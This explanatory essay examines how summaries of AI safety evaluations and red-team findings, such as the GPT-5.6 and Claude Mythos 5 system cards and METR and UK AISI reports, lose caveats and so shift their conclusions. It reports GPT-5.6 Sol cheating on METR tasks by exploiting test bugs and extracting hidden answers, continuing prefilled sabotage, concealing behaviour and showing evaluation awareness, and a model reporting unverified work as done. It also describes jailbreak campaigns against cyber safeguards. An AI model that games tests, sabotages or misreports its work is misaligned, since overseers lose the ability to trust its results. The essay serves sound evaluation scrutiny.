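# How omitted caveats in summaries of AI safety evaluations and red-team findings change their apparent conclusions

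## What a safety evaluation reports and how it is summarised

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of tests of whether the model could do serious harm, help a person do it, or act in ways its developer did not intend. Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually before a release, and outside evaluators such as government institutes and non-profit groups run others. The developer then publishes the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that publication gives the public some evidence for a developer's safety claims and lets third parties examine the methods.

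These documents have grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to about 80 pages, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to more than 300. They are also hard to read. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found recurring complaints that details of the test conditions were missing or scattered across sources, and that technical vocabulary made the reporting inaccessible to non-experts. Most people therefore see only someone else's summary of an evaluation, which may be a page, a sentence or a number. Shorter summaries have less room for caveats, and without them a result can seem to show something that the tests did not establish.

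### The main kinds of evaluation

Capability tests measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous task or the steps that lead to one. Developers compare the results with a risk threshold, the capability level at which their own policies require stronger protection. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models.

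A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. That effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to draw out a model's full ability. In its August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it tests the same models at different reasoning settings. It runs capability assessments at maximum effort to find an upper bound, and safety tests such as those for disallowed content at the lowest setting it deploys, because most use happens there.

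Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or by programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. To interpret any red-team result, a reader needs to know whether the system was tested with the filters and refusals that ordinary users meet. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra filters that redirect requests about cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cyber tests while Fable 5 scores about level with it, so a cyber score for "the new Claude model" is hard to interpret without knowing which configuration was tested.

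An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. In one Anthropic trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with Mythos 5's help on a scenario involving a novel chemical agent, and three more worked on it with only the internet. Outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but a one-line summary can easily omit that this group had three people.

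Tests of the model's own conduct, often called alignment evaluations, look for deception, sabotage or disregard of instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would sabotage AI safety research. According to OpenAI, the institute confirmed no sabotage when the model worked from a clean start. The institute also ran a prefilled test, in which the model continues a record that already contains actions it did not choose. The record in this test contained sabotage, and the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The institute saw signs of this awareness in 3.2% of clean-start runs and 9% of prefilled runs. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced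 it in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of its predecessor. Low figures are ambiguous, and OpenAI concedes that the model may be less aware or may merely show it less.

### One result and its retellings

Test results pass through several writers before they reach the public, each with different readers and less space than the one before. The lengths in the table come from one evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, except in the last row, where the digest is about an earlier model.

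| Account | Writer | Intended readers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw runs | The evaluator's software, as logs and scores | The evaluator's staff | More than 100 tasks |
| Evaluator's report | The evaluator | Researchers, developers, officials | About 700 words in its summary |
| Excerpt in the system card | The developer | Specialists checking one risk | One paragraph, under 200 words |
| Executive summary or introduction | The developer | People who will read no further into the card | Two pages on all tests; one sentence on this risk |
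| Launch post | The developer | Customers and journalists | A passage in a product announcement |
| News story | A journalist | The general public | A few hundred words |
| AI-generated digest | A language model | Subscribers who want the gist | Five minutes' reading |

METR, a non-profit research group, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the model's successes and failures to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment or extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

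The figure therefore depends on how METR treats those runs, and its report of June 26 gives three results (METR, 2026). Counting the cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, yields about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes yields more than 270 hours. Discarding them yields 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, it still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research. The report also discloses another limit at the start, which is that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that nobody should treat the evaluation as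 robust formal oversight.

In the system card of July 9, OpenAI summarises METR's evaluation in a paragraph that is fair on the main point. It tells the reader that the measurement depends heavily on how cheating is treated and that METR did not consider it robust. OpenAI leaves out the three figures, their intervals and the approval requirement, and adds its own explanation that the behaviour may reflect training for persistence. In the card's opening pages, OpenAI reduces the subject to a statement that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI made that determination itself, as METR had given its view only on Critical, the level above High.

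The launch post is even more general. OpenAI describes its "most extensive evaluation period yet", a phrase that conveys how much evaluation it did but not what it found.

Journalists who went back to METR's report kept its main caveat but lost some smaller ones. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the main caveat in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and METR's judgement that no value in it is reliable. METR had also said that the model's cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated on one particular harness, the software through which a model receives its tools, and had warned that prompts and task wording can influence the rate. The Decoder left out these qualifications and reported the highest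 rate ever recorded among publicly tested models.

The closest example for the last stage is an article that its publisher labels as AI-generated, about METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours when the model exploits the test code, and here too the headline includes the condition.

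METR's result was probably an easy one to retell. The cheating was the news, so a writer who dropped the scoring rule would have had no story. Findings with a less conspicuous qualification are more exposed, especially when a writer merges several of them. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, asserts that Apollo, METR and UK AISI all found evidence of the model actively concealing its behaviour during safety evaluations. METR did list concealment among the model's faults, partly on the strength of incidents that OpenAI had reported to it. UK AISI saw it in most of the roughly 1% of prefilled runs where sabotage continued, and in machine-learning tasks with impossible targets. But OpenAI's account of Apollo's work contains no such finding. It describes a model that often misjudged what the test was measuring, and no evidence of a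 substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. (OpenAI's account is of course itself a retelling.)

### Caveats, omissions and three other faults

A caveat is a statement that limits what a result supports. Some caveats describe the test conditions. UK AISI tested the model Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks and noted that, because these had no active defenders, it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Other caveats state uncertainty, like METR's interval from 5 to 40 hours, or supply a comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. A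 caveat can also describe how much effort went into getting a result. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on tests of its ability to evade monitoring, but Anthropic adds that optimised prompts or further training brought it close to the level that Mythos Preview had reached without such help.

Checking whether a summary has lost a caveat requires comparing it with the source document, which is the fullest available account of the evaluation. For OpenAI's paragraph on METR, the source is METR's report, and for the opening pages of the system card, it is the rest of the card. The source document may itself be incomplete. METR's report condenses runs that outsiders cannot inspect, and OpenAI describes its chapter on safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal document. Often there is no second account to consult either. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered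 about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

A summary's apparent conclusion is what a reasonable reader who saw only the summary would take the evaluation to show. Summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could support opposite conclusions. One that gave only "11.3 hours" would place the model behind Mythos Preview, for which METR had measured at least 16 hours, while one that gave only "more than 270 hours" would suggest that it can be trusted with nearly seven weeks of a person's work. Both figures are correctly calculated from the same runs, but they use different scoring rules. Leaving out the rule makes the model look safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

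Every summary leaves things out, since one that kept every condition in a 300-page card would be too long to be useful. An omission is material if restoring the missing caveat would change the reader's conclusion or decision, whatever the writer's reason for leaving it out. A writer may drop a caveat to mislead readers, but also to save space, to comply with a confidentiality agreement, to avoid helping an attacker, or because its importance was not obvious.

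An omitted caveat is easily confused with other faults, and an invented example may help distinguish them. The developer of a model named Heron gives it 50 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 4, with one attempt at each task and its safeguards on. A press officer writes, "Heron solved only 4 of 50 hacking tasks." The sentence is true, but most readers will take it to mean that Heron is poor at hacking. Many of the 46 failures may instead have been refusals. The press officer has omitted the caveat that the safeguards were on, which is material for anyone who worries about users getting past them.

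If the press officer had written that Heron solved none of the tasks, the statement would have been false, and adding the test conditions would not have made it true. Suppose instead that the developer had also run the tasks with the safeguards off, had seen Heron solve 31, and had published nothing about it. A summary could then repeat the report word for word and still mislead the public, because the report itself left out that evaluation. Or suppose that the report gives every test condition in full but concludes that Heron could not help anyone attack a hospital. Fifty tasks with one attempt each cannot establish that, so the conclusion is unsupported even in the full report, and a summary that repeats it accurately has omitted nothing.

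Readers need different evidence to detect each fault. They can find a false statement or an omitted caveat by comparing the summary with its source document. An unreported evaluation appears in neither text, so only someone who knows what testing took place can discover it. Recognising an unsupported conclusion requires enough knowledge of the subject to judge what 50 break-in tasks can show.

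## How a missing caveat changes what a result supports

The press officer's sentence about the invented model Heron is misleading because a test result supports a claim only under the conditions of the test. When the sentence omits those conditions, 4 successes in 50 tasks seem to support a much broader claim about what Heron can do. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, asks reviewers to work out the narrowest claim that the evidence supports. Omitting a caveat instead widens the claim without adding evidence.

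### Types of caveat

All the results in the table are invented. The last column describes how the shorter sentence is likely to affect a reader who never sees the longer one.

| Caveat | Without it | With it | Reader is likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Heron wrote working malware in 30 of 50 tests. | With its filters switched off, Heron wrote working malware in 30 of 50 tests. | Too alarmed |
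| Setting | Heron took over a company network. | Heron took over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. | Too alarmed |
| Elicitation | Heron could not plan the synthesis. | Heron did not plan the synthesis in one afternoon of simple prompting. | Too reassured |
| Statistical uncertainty | Heron gave no harmful answers. | Heron gave no harmful answers in 100 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. | Too reassured |
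| Comparison group | Novices with Heron completed 60% of the plan. | Novices with Heron completed 60% of the plan, and novices with only the internet completed 55%. | Too alarmed |
| Validity: evaluation awareness | Heron never sabotaged its work. | Heron never sabotaged its work, but in 40% of runs it remarked that this was probably a test. | Too reassured |
| Validity: saturated test | Heron knows no more virology than last year's model. | Heron and last year's model both scored 98%, close to the most that the test can show. | Too reassured |
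| Access and independence | Outside experts found no serious risk. | Outside experts, who had three days and needed the developer's approval to publish, found no serious risk. | Too reassured |
| Rule behind the verdict | Heron is below the danger threshold. | Heron solved 24 of 50 tasks, and its developer set the threshold at 25. | Too reassured |

In the first row, the short sentence suggests that anyone with an account could get malware from Heron. The longer one matters mainly to readers concerned about model theft or users bypassing its filters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to specify which safety measures were active during a test and how the testers adapted to them.

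A success is usually, but not always, less alarming when the setting was simulated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. Real defenders would make the network harder to attack, but a real network might also offer routes that the simulation did not contain.

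*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which in an early test exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% result therefore reflected the test setup as well as the model.

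The comparison group shows how much of a result is due to the model. If novices complete 55% of the plan with only the internet and 60% with Heron, Heron may have added about five percentage points, and in a small trial even that difference may be due to chance.

Validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a hacking test might deliberately do badly, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can reveal bad intentions but can never provide robust evidence of good ones. If two models both answer 98 out of 100 questions correctly, the test is saturated and can no longer register an improvement, however large. Reuel and colleagues therefore want every report to explain the floor and ceiling of its scores. The test items may also be unlike anything the model receives in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations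 Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary, so the finding does not show how well the benchmarks represent requests from real attackers.

Caveats about access and independence concern what an outside evaluator was able to look for and free to publish. They rarely change the numbers, but they do change how much the phrase "outside experts" should add to a reader's confidence, since three days of restricted testing may have been too short to find a serious problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to disclose notable disagreements over what the results mean. A short summary can easily present these disagreements as a single opinion.

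A verdict such as "below the threshold" combines a result with a decision rule, and a reader who sees only the verdict can check neither. Heron scored 24 out of 50, one task short of its threshold. Sampling error alone gives that score a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 62%, so the result barely distinguishes a model just below the threshold from one well above it. *The Illusion of Evaluation* requires an evaluation record to state the decision rule, its relevance to the harm in question and the person authorised to accept the remaining uncertainty. If no defensible threshold exists, evaluators should not derive one from the score.

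### What a test without failures leaves open

A report of zero adverse events can be misleadingly reassuring, a problem medical researchers faced long before AI researchers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple formula for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

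Suppose Heron gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of 100 harmless answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. At any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a clean test makes such rates implausible. It is only weak evidence against lower rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass this test about 90% of the time.

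The 3% is an upper limit, not an estimate, but the difference between it and zero can matter a great deal once a model is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. Zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a rate of 3%, which would produce 30,000 harmful answers over a million requests like those in the test, and with a rate of one in 100,000, which would produce ten.

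All this assumes that the attempts are independent, and test designers often write many versions of the same prompt. If Heron's 100 prompts were ten groups of ten paraphrases, and the model always treated a whole group alike, the testers would really have made ten attempts. The upper limit would then be about 26%. Correlation is usually weaker than that. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur describes makes the 100 prompts worth about 53, for a limit of roughly 5.5%. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.)

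The meaning of "attempt" matters even more in red teaming. If an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt, because a second would mean starting again with a different person or a new approach. One failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% for attempts of that kind. "Heron withstood 100 attacks" could describe either 100 separate attempts or one conversation with 100 messages from the expert.

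Asking each question only once can also hide failures, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 samples for each configuration it tested. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's word choice.

A summary that omits the number of attempts can also make a good result look weaker than it is. Kaur calculates that if a harm would occur once in 100 attempts, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. No failures in 520 prompts would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%. A reader who distrusts every clean result would undervalue such a test unless the summary gave the number of attempts.

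### What "not found" can mean

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for harm. The rule of 3/*n* accounts only for the number of cases, so the thoroughness of the search needs a separate calculation.

Suppose a reader thinks, before hearing of any test, that there is a 20% chance that Heron has some dangerous ability. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm. The table shows what a negative result would then mean, using 1,000 imaginary models, 200 of which have the ability.

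| | Test detects the ability 90% of the time | Test detects the ability 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability that test positive | 180 | 60 |
| Models with the ability that test negative | 20 | 140 |
| Models without the ability, all negative | 800 | 800 |
| All negative results | 820 | 940 |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 2.4% | 14.9% |

The reader should think there is about a 2% chance that Heron has the ability after the sensitive test, but about a 15% chance after the weak one, which is not far below the starting estimate. "The testers did not find the ability" is true in both cases, so a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which test was used.

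The detection rate is hard to obtain. Researchers can estimate it by running the same test on a reference model known to have the ability, called a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the resulting rate. Even a measured rate may be too high for the model in question, if that model recognises the test and behaves differently while the reference model does not. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, because they see no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. Their argument shows that a negative result cannot prove an ability absent, but some negative results are still stronger evidence than others, and the difference between 2% and 15% would matter to most people deciding whether to release Heron.

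A test's false alarm rate also affects what its result supports. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails against Heron, a reader who started with a 20% probability that Heron is unsafe should still put it at about 14%, nearly as high as after the weak test. Red-team reports usually give an attack success rate, but not how often the same attacks would succeed against a model known to be acceptable.

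### How caveats disappear over several retellings

A finding may be retold four times between an evaluator's report and an AI-generated digest. If each writer independently has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the chance that it reaches the digest is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The caveat is more likely to be lost than kept, even if no single writer is especially careless. Each writer would have to keep it about 97% of the time for it to reach the digest 90% of the time. If a result has three such caveats, all three would reach the digest only about 7% of the time.

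The 0.8 is an invented number, and real caveats differ in how noticeable they are. Suppose half of them are striking and every writer keeps them, as happened with METR's warning about cheating, while each writer keeps each of the dull ones with a probability of 0.6. The first retelling still keeps 80% of the caveats on average, but after four retellings all the striking caveats remain and only 13% of the dull ones do. Whether a caveat is striking has little to do with whether it is material. A note about safeguards or a small comparison group can be material but dull.

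The calculation also assumes that each writer works only from the previous version. Such a writer cannot restore a caveat that an earlier writer dropped, and may not suspect that there was one. If a journalist works from the evaluator's report instead, the caveat has an 80% chance of reaching that journalist's readers, even if intermediate versions omitted it.

### Why readers fill the gap

People rarely treat an unqualified sentence as incomplete and refuse to conclude anything from it, though a careful reader could in principle. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why they don't in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. Listeners rely on these expectations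 to work out what a speaker suggests without stating it, which Grice called implicature. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has not called the friend dishonest, but the listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison.

Leaving out a caveat can imply that there was none to report. Readers of "Heron solved only 4 of 50 hacking tasks" expect the writer to have included whatever they need to judge Heron's skill. A cooperative writer would have mentioned it if filters had blocked most of the attempts, so readers conclude that nothing like that happened, even though the writer never said so. They could ask about this in a conversation, but not when reading a published summary.

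Grice distinguished several ways of failing to follow a maxim. A speaker who openly opts out, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed", lets listeners know that something is missing, whereas one who quietly violates the maxim is "liable to mislead". Developers can opt out openly where full disclosure would be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises them to withhold sensitive details from the public when necessary, but to give those details to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the report. Readers then know that the details exist and that someone else has seen them.

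A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, and its public offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. After its share price fell by 41%, an investor sued. The court held unanimously that the securities rule in question does not cover pure omissions, only those that make something the company did state misleading. The decision concerns investors and sets no standard for AI safety reports, but the distinction fits them well. A developer that publishes "only 4 of 50" without mentioning the filters has told a half-truth, while one that publishes nothing about Heron's hacking ability has been silent.

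Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, study people who deliberately mislead others with true statements. For example, Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could tell a friend that he and his partner reached the finals of a world championship for pairs without mentioning that 10% of the pairs did. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that such deception is often as harmful as lying and probably more common, because it is harder to detect and a speaker who is caught can claim to have been misunderstood. They offer no measurements to support this conjecture. They use "paltering" only for deliberate deception, but a reader misled by a summary ends up with the same false belief whether the writer was dishonest or merely short of space.

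Checking each sentence for falsehoods will not catch a half-truth. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an account on which a lie requires a statement, so leaving a statement out is not by itself a lie. A press officer accused of lying about Heron could answer that every sentence was true.

### The restoration test

Readers can also use the definition of a material omission to find one. In this restoration test, they put the caveat back into the summary and check whether the conclusion or the decision changes.

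If the automatic scoring program had crashed on one of Heron's tasks and a tester had judged the result by hand, the sentence about Heron's 4 successes could leave out that caveat without misleading anyone. The tester might have made a mistake, but that could change the score only to 3 or 5, and nobody who thought a model with 4 successes was poor at hacking would think differently of one with 5.

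The omitted caveat is that Heron had only one attempt at each task, whereas an attacker can try repeatedly. If Heron had the same 8% chance of success on every task each time, it would solve about 81% of them in 20 attempts, or roughly 40 of the 50. If it could always solve the same 4 tasks and never the others, 20 attempts would add nothing. The single-attempt result fits both possibilities, so it supports "Heron is unreliable at hacking on a first attempt" rather than "Heron is poor at hacking". A security team might well prepare differently for the two.

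Checking caveats one at a time can miss their combined effect. If Heron had solved 24 tasks and the threshold were 26, one doubtful score could not change the verdict, but two could. Caveats can also offset each other. Leaving the safeguards on during the test probably lowers the score relative to what the underlying model can do, while giving Heron hints raises it. A summary that mentions only one of these facts may mislead readers more than a summary that omits both.

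### Materiality and the reader

Whether an omitted caveat is material depends on who is reading. *The Illusion of Evaluation* notes that the same result can justify fixing a fault without supporting any estimate of how common the fault is. An engineer fixing the fault can ignore a caveat about how the testers chose their prompts, but an official who wants to know how many people the fault will affect needs that caveat.

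It does not follow that materiality is arbitrary, because it is often possible to work out which readers a caveat matters to. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory, in which a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of releasing a dangerous model. In the earlier table, those odds are 20 to 800 after the sensitive test and 140 to 800 after the weak one. Someone who thinks that a dangerous release is twice as bad as a needless delay would release Heron in both cases. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would delay in both. For anyone whose ratio lies between about 6 and 40, the detection rate decides the matter. (These limits would shift for readers who started from a different probability than 20%.)

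An internal memo can be written for one kind of reader, but a public summary reaches many kinds. Its writer therefore has good reason to keep any caveat that would change the decision of a substantial group of readers, even if it wouldn't change the writer's own.

### When caveats bury the result

A more practical objection is that a summary full of caveats is hard to read and may hide its main finding. In discussing his second maxim of quantity, Grice observed that excess information can confuse listeners by raising side issues, and can mislead them if they assume it was included for a particular reason. A reader who learns that a tester scored one of Heron's tasks by hand may start to suspect the whole evaluation. General disclaimers have a different problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends acknowledging that passing a benchmark does not guarantee safety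 against untested risks. That is true of both thorough and careless tests, so saying it does not help a reader tell them apart.

The objection is a reason not to list every caveat, but a much weaker reason to omit the material ones, which are often short. "With its filters on, Heron solved 4 of 50 hacking tasks at the first attempt" is only a few words longer than the press officer's version. A later writer is also less likely to cut caveats that are part of the claim than a separate sentence of warnings at the end. Experiments would be needed to show how much attention readers pay to such wording.

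When a result has too many material caveats to fit in one sentence, a writer with room for only one can make a weaker claim instead of a heavily qualified strong one. If Heron's testers had three days, little access and a test that the model probably recognised, "The tests did not settle whether Heron can carry out attacks" is short, and a reader can rely on it without knowing the details. Writers seldom choose such a claim, perhaps because it is a less attractive headline than "Heron is safe" or "Heron is dangerous".

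## Executive summaries compared with the reports they summarise

Developers sometimes publish the more cautious claim in their summaries. In the executive summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concedes that its verdict on biological weapons is a close call, but just before that, it makes a preliminary outside test sound like a confirmation. Anthropic prints conclusions from METR and UK AISI in the evaluators' own words, so readers can trace a finding from the evaluator's statement to Anthropic's interpretation in the body of the card, and then to a clause in the two-page summary.

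### Automated AI research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 meets neither. In the executive summary, it writes that the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers" and that the model's capabilities are on the expected trendline. Anthropic adds that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

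Someone who read only the summary would probably believe that METR had tested Mythos 5 and found it well short of a human engineer, but METR's statement supports much less. METR calls its evaluation preliminary. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The tasks did not provide one, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR concludes that the model is likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks, but believes that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

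METR does use the word "consistent", but for the narrower claim that its results fit a roughly on-trend advance. Because the tasks set no upper limit on the model's capability, the same results would also fit a more capable model. METR preferred the on-trend reading partly because of a small amount of additional evidence that Anthropic had shared, so the outside confirmation rests to some extent on the developer's own information. The printed statement does not compare the model with Anthropic's engineers.

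The wording also becomes more certain towards the front of the card. Directly below METR's statement, Anthropic writes that it *interprets* the statement as consistent with its own determination. In an overview near the start of the same chapter, Anthropic writes that METR "reached conclusions consistent with this determination". The executive summary presents the consistency as a fact about the testing, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that it began as Anthropic's interpretation.

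The result of the restoration test depends on the reader here. Anthropic says its most important evidence was its own staff's experience with the model, so anyone who trusts the company's judgement would lose little by not knowing the limits of METR's work. But METR is the only outside party the summary names on this subject, so the missing caveat is material for a reader who discounts what developers say about their own products. Including it would have made the original sentence only seven words longer: "Preliminary testing by METR, which could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, was consistent with this conclusion."

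The summary also omits Anthropic's statement in the body that its automated research tasks no longer provide evidence that Mythos 5 falls short of the risk threshold, and that its decision no longer relies on them. In earlier cards, Anthropic used these tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model which failed them could not speed up research much. Mythos 5 exceeds the thresholds for top human performance on all but one. In a code-optimisation task, for example, it made a program about 431 times faster, where Anthropic equates a speedup of 300 with 40 hours of human effort. The exception is a compiler-writing task, in which it passed 85.3% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%.

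Without that information, "well below the capability level of our human engineers" sounds like a test score. It rests mainly on the impressions of people who used the model at work, which Anthropic illustrates with failures from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not. These would be serious faults in an engineer, and they make the verdict plausible. But Anthropic used Claude to find the failures, and it gives no matching count for its human staff. It also keeps most of its measurements of how much AI speeds up its research private, for competitive reasons. This kind of evidence is much harder for an outsider to assess than a score.

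### The trendline

The phrase about the expected trendline is the least accurate part of the summary's passage on AI research. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single capability index and plots it against time. Mythos 5 scores 161.29, which is above the line fitted to the frontier models before Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's caption, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 depart from the line, while the weaker Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are on it.

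Anthropic argues that this is reassuring. If AI were speeding up its own development, each new model should rise further above the old trendline than the last. Mythos 5 is above it by about as much as Mythos Preview was, so Anthropic concludes that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier pace. That is a reasonable reading of the chart, but it is a weaker claim than being on the trendline, and it depends on two models released about two months apart. Their 95% intervals overlap heavily (157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview). With so little data, it would be hard to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of an acceleration.

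The simplification in the executive summary was already present in Anthropic's conclusion to the chapter on AI research, which describes the model as remaining on the established trend. Even an accurate summary of that conclusion would therefore have omitted the jump.

The same chapter contains a caveat that has the opposite effect. One task measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved a factor of 69.61, which would be a 64% improvement on the 42.42 published in the card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then discovered that its earlier runs had used a mixture of processors. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview reached 60.81, so the improvement is only about 14%. A journalist who compared the new score with the old published one would quote both correctly but greatly exaggerate the improvement.

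### Cyber safeguards

In the executive summary, Anthropic concludes that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The parenthesis is a real caveat, but the sentence omits who tried, for how long and with what access, and these details vary a great deal in the body of the report.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; unfinished at release | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
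| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One exploit task and several simpler tasks completed, no universal jailbreak |
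| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Not specified | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

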